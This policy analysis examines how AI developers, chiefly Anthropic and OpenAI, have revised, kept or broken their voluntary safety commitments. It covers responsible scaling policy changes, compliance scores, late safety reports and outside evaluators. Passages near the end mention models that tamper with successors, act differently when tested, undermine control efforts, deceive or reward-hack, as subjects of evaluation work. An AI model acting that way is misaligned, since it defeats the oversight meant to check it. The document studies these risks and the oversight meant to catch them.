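Version 2.2 took effect eight days before ASL-3 did. Until then, the only insiders excluded from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the main danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so protecting against them would hardly change the risk.

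The argument is plausible, but Anthropic lowered its security standard the week before meeting it. If the company's security could not have stopped a sophisticated insider, the older wording would have forced it to choose between holding back its new model and breaking its policy. Outsiders can't tell whether it was in that position. The ASL-3 episode is still evidence that the policy changed what the company did, though the policy held it to a lower standard than before.

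The small revisions of 2026 tightened some promises and loosened others. Version 3.2 is the clearest tightening. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This shifts power within the company and adds no requirements for its models, but it counts as tighter because Anthropic's managers can no longer choose a reviewer alone. In version 3.4, Anthropic agreed to disclose each redaction in its public reports, which it was already doing. It also cut the guaranteed readership of its unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of the material, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading report.

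Most of the tightening since 2024 has affected reports, reviews and oversight, while the loosening has more often affected when safeguards apply and how strong they must be. The main exceptions are the thresholds Anthropic added in versions 2.0 and 2.1.

Some changes also don't show up in the policy's version numbers. Since February, Anthropic has kept many of its concrete goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise without issuing a new policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or substantially modified. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported finishing this in October 2026, almost three months early, and removed the goal from the roadmap. Removing a completed goal isn't a sign of instability, but someone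 who followed only the policy would also miss the change if Anthropic made a goal easier.

### How version 3.0 removed the pause commitment

For nearly two and a half years, Anthropic's policy rested on one promise, that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with this promise. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 changed a good deal else in the policy but kept the promise.

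In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out the plans whatever other companies do. The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model in two situations that depend on how its competitors are doing. Version 3.1 added a reminder that the company may also pause whenever it thinks best, which adds no protection because it was always free to do that.

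Anthropic did take on new duties in exchange. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the dangers other developers already create, its board and the trust must both approve the report. Outsiders therefore learn more about the risks than before, but the company has promised less restraint.

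Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which any party that acts well alone does badly. The risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe.

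This argument is serious and doesn't depend on Anthropic being especially virtuous. But the company concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected the problem, before any rival had forced the choice. The old policy also had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, so it could have kept the promise and used that exception if needed. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will commit until the others have.

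The second reason was about incentives inside the company. Under an if-then rule, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold know that a "yes" could stop the company's work, so they have a reason to say "no" or to put off deciding while they look for more evidence. The measurements were imprecise enough for this to matter. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not have the abilities of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later. That threshold called for a written case about the risk of misaligned models, so a "yes" would not by itself have meant a pause, and the short interval is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive for replacing the policy.

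The incentive argument could be made against any rule with a penalty, because a penalty gives people a reason to deny that the rule applies. The usual remedy is to let someone else decide whether it does. Anthropic instead mostly removed the penalty. It also brought in outside reviewers, but they comment on the company's judgement and cannot overrule it.

The rewrite doesn't seem to count as adaptation, a change that preserves a rule's effect. The old rule required Anthropic to hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 often lets the company go ahead if it explains itself. Anthropic could argue that the purpose was always to lower the risk to the world, and that version 3.0 serves that purpose better.

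Anthropic's later lobbying suggests that it meant what it said about acting alone. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would stop developers from training or deploying models past certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company used to promise something close to this on its own, so it seems to object to being the only one bound by such a rule.

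*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the statement and released it the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it has more than 1,000 signatories. Hendrycks directs the Center, so the newsletter is not a neutral source on the statement.

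"Weakened" is accurate. "Quietly" fits the footnote change of May 2025 better than it fits version 3.0, which Anthropic announced in a post that gave its reasons. Some critics go further and call the 3.0 rewrite a broken promise. Anthropic would answer that it always described the policy as a living document, and that it withdrew the promise openly before any model had put it in breach. Both views are partly right. Anthropic did not break the promise while it was in force, but a promise to stop at a dangerous point is worth very little if the company can withdraw it as that point approaches.

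Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they were right, the commitment was not very stable even before February 2026. It had lasted through three revisions because nobody had yet tried to apply it, much like the clauses on fair elections in Mexico's 1917 constitution.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It introduced the threshold in version 2.0, split it in two in version 2.1, and reworded the upper one in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The wording mattered because the company's models were getting close to the threshold.

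Anthropic's earlier text referred to fitting two years of AI progress into one. This could mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, or that it had doubled the rate of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning. That is probably harder to satisfy, since computing power and other things also limit progress, so doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double its rate. Anthropic nevertheless described the revision as minor.

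Version 3.4 then settled what "double" should be measured against. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Write *r* for the current or expected rate, *b* for the rate without AI's help, and *h* for the fastest earlier rate. The threshold requires

*r* ≥ 2*b* and *r* ≥ 2*h*.

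Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold in one year.

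Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from nine times to four, but AI researchers raised it to sixteen. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because sixteen is four squared. But the threshold would not be met, because sixteen is far below 81. A reader of the earlier wording could reasonably have thought the threshold was met.

A change that took effect on 8 July 2026 removed one of the ways Anthropic could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that it meant the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that if other factors keep slowing progress, the trend may continue without speeding up. That is a fair account of the threshold's purpose.

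A week later the question had become urgent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covered the models the company had on 15 July, included a section on the updated threshold and estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner recounts that METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

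So Anthropic narrowed a threshold when its models were, on one estimate, within a few per cent of it. This resembles what happened in May 2025, but this time, as the evidence mounted, the company declared that it had met the threshold instead of revising it again. It made the declaration in an amendment to its stock market prospectus on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It could have waited, since it did not consider even its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold.

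This fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, since the company said yes based on a forecast once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But securities law may have had more to do with the declaration than the safety policy did, because a company selling shares can be sued if it leaves important risks out of its prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

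A week before the declaration, Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing on an earlier amendment, reported that the company had also warned investors it might rewrite the policy. Companies disclose even unlikely risks to investors, so the warning isn't evidence that it planned to do so. But investors who read it had little reason to treat the current version as settled.

### Other developers and technical standards

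Anthropic is easiest to compare with other developers up to the end of September 2025, because California passed SB 53 that month and frameworks started to become a legal duty. By then, Anthropic had revised its policy three times in about two years, or once every eight months. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, also about once every eight months. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it once, in April 2025. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a revised framework that August. Meta published its framework in February 2025 and did not substantially rewrite it in the months that followed.

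Before 2026, Anthropic changed its policy about as often as Google DeepMind and more often than OpenAI. Its revisions became unusually frequent only after version 3.0. The comparison covers just five companies over two years, and xAI and Meta had barely begun, but it gives little reason to think Anthropic was unusually fickle from the start.

The changes differed more in direction than in number. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, leaving it to the company's other policies, and allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind expanded its framework five months later, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and covering models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. Both companies had seen much the same evidence about persuasive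 AI, so outside events can't fully explain why OpenAI narrowed its list of risks while Google DeepMind lengthened its own.

A low count of revisions can also make a company look better than it should. Anthropic's early policy gave testing intervals and margins in numbers, and the company soon had to correct them. A developer that promises only to test "regularly" never needs to change that sentence. Counting revisions therefore makes companies look worse for being precise and for keeping a public log.

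Technical safety standards change more slowly. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards at least every five years and often confirms them unchanged. A new edition of the American electrical wiring code comes out every three years. At one revision every 4.2 months, Anthropic would revise its policy about eight times in that time.

AI changes much faster than wiring, so a three-year cycle would probably leave a framework useless by its second year. The fixed schedule is a more useful comparison than the cycle's length. Electricians know years ahead when the next edition will appear, and a builder about to fail an inspection can't bring the date forward. Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, including the week before a requirement takes effect. If it limited ordinary revisions to fixed dates, it could still keep up with its models, and changes like version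 2.2 would look much less suspicious.

### The White House commitments after the change of administration

Joint promises change far less often than company frameworks, partly because texts like the Seoul commitments let each company rewrite the details itself. The commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 faced a better test of stability when the government changed. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order was separate from the companies' promises, so revoking it did not cancel them. The companies had said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

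None of the main signatories is known to have withdrawn. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed a page about the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would show more clearly where its practices matched them.

On paper, the 2023 commitments survived. The Trump administration's accord of September 2026 doesn't repeal them, and five of its six signatories (all but xAI) had also signed the earlier text. But this was a fairly gentle test, because nobody in Washington wanted anything that the commitments forbade. The new government could ignore them without attacking them, and the companies gained nothing by renouncing them in public. Peru's constitutional limit on presidential terms faced a harder test, because a president wanted a third term.

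### Whether the promises held when they became costly

Companies have had few occasions to decide whether to keep a promise when doing so would be expensive, slow them down or put them behind competitors. In May 2025, Anthropic mostly kept to its requirement for ASL-3 safeguards, although this was moderately burdensome. It dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance before those tests were due. It kept its pause commitment for longer, but removed it more than eight months before declaring in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. The pause commitment was meant for situations like this, although it might not have applied in November because Anthropic based its declaration on models it had not yet built.

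The third premise is therefore true of Anthropic's promise to hold models back, at least if the test is whether a rule survives once it is no longer easy to keep. The premise is much less convincing for the duties to publish and review, which the company has generally extended. The evidence for the other developers is thinner. OpenAI's new flexibility supports the premise, but Google DeepMind's additions do not.

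Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 complicates this. On the 30th, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). And it would try waiting 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to research ways of making later models more capable.

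Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about the technical race, but the financial cost is less clear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have liked the caution or reacted to something else in the announcement.

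Mowshowitz, a long-standing critic of AI companies, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The delay is a point in Anthropic's favour, but it is evidence more about the company's present leaders than about its rules, since a voluntary delay depends entirely on those leaders not changing their minds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He also hopes to formalise the new steps over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can drop the 14-day wait without even issuing a version 3.5.

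## Compliance: how far companies have done what they promised

The fourth premise is that the commitments are poorly enforced. Routine compliance counts as enforcement even without penalties, so the first question is what the companies have done. Researchers have scored many companies at once, while journalists and campaigners have documented individual cases. Both kinds of evidence are less direct than they look, because the companies control most of the information.

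### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration. Fifteen signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently gave each company a one or a zero on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

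The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

A score of one means only that a company had published enough evidence of keeping that part of its promise, so these figures don't show that companies kept about half their promises. Wang and colleagues used material that the companies had released by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, which means the study measures disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information about their practices. A company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them if it published no evidence.

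This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail, and some of the eleven hardly develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three security indicators, so it seems possible to publish something without helping thieves. The low average is only weak evidence that companies' security is bad, though it is good evidence that they say little about it.

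Companies averaged 34% on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. These low scores are more damaging because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has one has no obvious reason to hide it.

The study also gives some companies too much credit. The average for watermarking and similar labelling of AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that make no audio or images got those points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. All sixteen companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, but Wang and colleagues found evidence of risk information being shared in the forums of only seven. Meta got the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of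 child exploitation. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

An earlier survey by MIT Technology Review had similar results. In 2024 the magazine asked the seven original signatories how they had carried out the commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the survey found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting.

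### Who published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because publication is itself what the companies promised. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

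These grades combine whether a company published a framework with how good the framework was. The ten companies that fell short included Meta and xAI, even though both had published something by the deadline. METR's list from late 2025 is more useful for checking whether companies published a framework at all. It includes the six signatories without one and two doubtful cases: IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

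About ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not clearly met the one commitment that had a deadline. Most of the eight were not frontier developers, but two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (which METR lists as Zhipu AI), appear in the Future of Life Institute's index of nine leading companies. Both still had no framework in June 2026.

xAI met the first deadline in form. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop, and it promised a finished version within three months. It published that version on 20 August, 102 days late, and does not appear to have explained the delay. This is a clear breach of a small promise. It matters mainly because xAI was releasing new models in the meantime.

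### The AI Safety Index

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. They used evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

The index draws on companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. Some indicators use outside safety benchmark results, and others cover reported incidents and how the company responded. But much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents and from a survey that only five of them answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

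The index's entry on the Seoul commitments lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. It attributes the assessment of Anthropic to the company's own survey response. The entry places Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, although the experts gave Google DeepMind better grades both for its framework and overall. A company's view of its own progress may depend on how strictly it interprets its policy.

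The index also grades companies on many things they never promised. It includes DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Some of its indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. These are reasonable to consider when judging how responsible a company is, but an F does not show that the company broke its word.

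The finding that got the most attention was about stability. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakening of key commitments, and the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. A company that withdraws a promise before having to act on it has not broken it, so counting the withdrawal against both stability and compliance would make the commitments look weaker than they are.

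### Models released before their safety reports

The best-known accusations of broken promises concern safety reports that came late or not at all. Under the 2023 White House commitments, OpenAI and Google promised to publicly report information about each significant new model within the commitments' scope, including its limitations and safety test results. The table lists four disputed releases from 2025.

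| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None planned | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google's case is the hardest to defend. The company presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and let the public use it, so the commitments clearly covered it. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card (a short safety report) when the model became generally available. The first card came out before general availability, but critics found it short on detail. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. The company said it was fulfilling them.

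A safety report is most useful to outsiders before or when a model becomes available. The White House text set no deadline for reports, so Google was arguably slow rather than in breach of its promise. But if a company could postpone the report by calling a release experimental, the promise would be of little use in the weeks when a model is newest and least understood.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 would get no separate system card because it was not a frontier model. Whether this broke the company's July 2023 promise depends on the meaning of "current". As Wang and colleagues quote it, the promise covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 among the examples. If "current" meant July 2023, a model clearly better than GPT-4 was covered. If the frontier moves as the industry advances, GPT-4.1 was probably exempt, since OpenAI already had stronger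 models. The second reading is more natural for a promise meant to last.

xAI took longest to publish, but it had made the weakest promise. It never signed the 2023 commitments, and the Seoul text asks companies to be open about how they are carrying out their commitments without requiring a report before each release. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had to wait six weeks to see any results.

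OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required protections against misalignment that were not in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the company had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied.

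Google chose a reading of "experimental" that let its release go ahead, and OpenAI did the same with "frontier" and again with its framework. Brinks and colleagues list this as one sign of a convenient interpretation. But such disputes reach the news only when the company has chosen the lenient reading, so a fair count would also have to include cases where a company read its rules strictly.

### Promises about what happens inside a company

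The most serious alleged breach concerns computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and former insiders told reporters it had never received anything close to the promised share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

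OpenAI could say that it still had three years to deliver and that other teams continued the work, but it published no figures that would settle the matter. Still, the promise was unusually expensive and specific, and the people best placed to know thought the company wasn't keeping it. Outsiders learned of the problem only because someone senior resigned and spoke publicly.

Anthropic, by contrast, reported its own shortfalls. In October 2024 it listed four, including the late round of tests. Another was almost clerical. The company had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, and an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to update the policy first.

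The other two shortfalls affected the quality of the testing. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. A model tested this way can look less dangerous than it is. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the margin in the policy, which was supposed to ensure that a model would stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in scale. The company said its methods could not yet predict this with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

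Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That seems fair for the missed deadline and the placeholder tests. It is harder to say for the weaker tests, because Anthropic relied partly on those tests to judge that the risk was low. People outside the company could not have found most of this without being told.

### Costly promises that companies kept

The main counterexample is Anthropic, which activated its promised ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 despite their drawbacks. In research Anthropic published earlier that year, a version of its classifiers raised the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and slightly increased the number of harmless requests it refused. Anthropic later reduced the computing its classifiers needed, but it couldn't have counted on this when it made the promise.

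The safeguards did not visibly delay the model, since both came out on the same day. The promise was also slightly easier to keep than the original one, because version 2.2 had narrowed the security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to keep these protections or replace them with others at least as strong. The promise therefore still applies, and Anthropic could still break it, even though most of the system of safety levels that produced it is gone.

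OpenAI did something similar two months later. It could not rule out that its ChatGPT agent would meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, so it treated the product as having crossed the relevant threshold in its framework and applied the stronger safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5 that August. These cases suggest that if-then rules can work at more than one company, at least when a company can meet the requirement by adding classifiers and monitoring to a product it is about to sell.

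No frontier developer is known to have held back a finished model for months because its own framework required it. The companies may always have had their safeguards ready in time, or they may have revised or interpreted the rules so that no delay was required. The public record doesn't show which, so compliance remains almost untested in the cases where it would be most expensive.

### Why more openness can make a company look worse

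A count of known breaches can be badly misleading because it depends on the share that becomes public as well as the number that occur. Suppose one company breaks its rules four times in a year but has good internal reporting and publishes what it finds, so that 90% of its breaches come out. The public will hear of three or four. If a second company breaks its rules twelve times but only 10% of its breaches come out, the public will hear of about one.

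Anthropic's list from October 2024 is a real example, since most of its rivals have published nothing comparable.

Scores based on disclosure, like those of Wang and colleagues, are biased in the opposite direction, because companies lose points for staying silent. The Future of Life Institute's index is probably biased the same way. In 2026, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell from a D to an F, although it is unclear how much its silence contributed. A company could do well on both kinds of measure by publishing plenty of policies and test results without disclosing where it had departed from its policies.

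Some reports of compliance are too vague to show whether companies kept their promises. The 2023 commitments covered sharing information about risks, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. The announcement may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

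Compliance is also hard to judge when a promise has no deadline. Meta's latest framework commits the company to publish a document describing how it intends its models to behave. It had not done so by June 2026, but nobody could call it late because it had set no deadline.

On this evidence, the premise that compliance is poor is too broad. The leading developers have usually published what they promised, though often late and sometimes only after public criticism. Many of the other Seoul signatories have not published a framework at all. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether companies have kept their promises about security, internal testing and the resources given to safety work. The few lapses disclosed range from trivial ones at Anthropic to what looks like a major one at OpenAI. Better evidence would have to come from people who can see inside the companies.

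### Who can see inside now

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined the models themselves. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent testing before release since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to work autonomously, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Such tests can reveal a dangerous model, but they are poor evidence of whether a company follows its own rules.

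Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally, and a misaligned model could already have done damage, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it uses it. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo sells services in this field, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

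METR tried a broader approach in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering the whole exercise. But the companies decided what confidential information METR could disclose, so readers of the public report could not be sure it included the worst of what METR saw.

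Anthropic's policy now requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge whether the conclusions were right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review. In all other cases, Anthropic promises only to work toward making outside review a regular practice.

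It is unclear whether the first condition now applies, because Anthropic's November declaration did not concern any existing model, and the duty to arrange a review depends on the models in the report. A company that wanted to avoid a review could use that distinction to argue that none is required.

When there is a review, the outside reviewers get the whole report except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold. They receive it within a week of when Anthropic's board and trust do, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except confidential details such as a model's design, size or cost. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board, so the reviewers will usually be commenting on a decision the company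 has already made.

When METR reviewed the August 2026 report, access to the private version let it calculate how close the company was to its threshold for automated research.

The annual outside check on Anthropic's procedures is narrower, because the policy excludes substantive outcomes from the review. A reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time without considering whether it was right. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result. If the company confirms that it has broken the policy in a way that affects safety, it must tell its board and "may" tell the public.

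In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. METR is independent in one important respect: it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it does accept access to models and free use of them from the companies. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has some reason to stay on good terms with that company, however honest the evaluator's staff are.

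OpenAI's compliance with its pledge on embedded evaluators is disputed. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. In November, the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and was glad the pilot was happening at all, but concluded that it did not meet the pledge.

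OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the September White House accord, but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about the accord is plausibly true. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so it may still grant wider access. So far, the company seems to have kept the promise it made jointly with its rivals but fallen short of the more demanding one its chief executive made alone.

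Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. The team will study whether models try to undermine efforts to control them or to align them or their successors, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without really doing the task).

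The four assessors will publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not see. This lets readers tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

These pilots should show a good deal about how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, but they are less likely to show whether it keeps its other promises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The list does not include the protection of model weights, the promise for which Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence.

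## Penalties: who can make a company keep its promise

Outside evaluators can publish what they find, but they can't fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. Since compliance has been patchy, the fourth premise now depends on whether anyone can punish a developer severely enough to deter it from breaking its commitments.

### Officers, boards and trusts

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the first person responsible for holding the company to its promise. Under the current policy, this officer approves decisions to develop or release models, handles reports that the company has broken the policy, and decides what the policy means where the wording is unclear. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy together, so the officer helps write the rules as well as interpreting them and judging whether colleagues have followed them.

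Anthropic has put some checks on the officer. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The board hears about all such complaints every quarter and must approve any change to the policy. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes, but the policy gives the trust no veto.

The policy contains no penalty. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which could mean anything from a reminder to a dismissal. After the four shortfalls of 2024, it changed its procedures and its text, and it isn't known to have disciplined anyone. That was reasonable for lapses it considered minor, but it shows little about how the company would treat a serious one. The trust's strongest power comes from outside the policy. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority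 of the company's directors, so the trustees could in principle replace a board that ignored its own rules.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit that oversees the company, has delayed models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its questions had held up other models too. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, calls this encouraging but notes that little is known about when and why the committee acted. The delays may have had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety framework.

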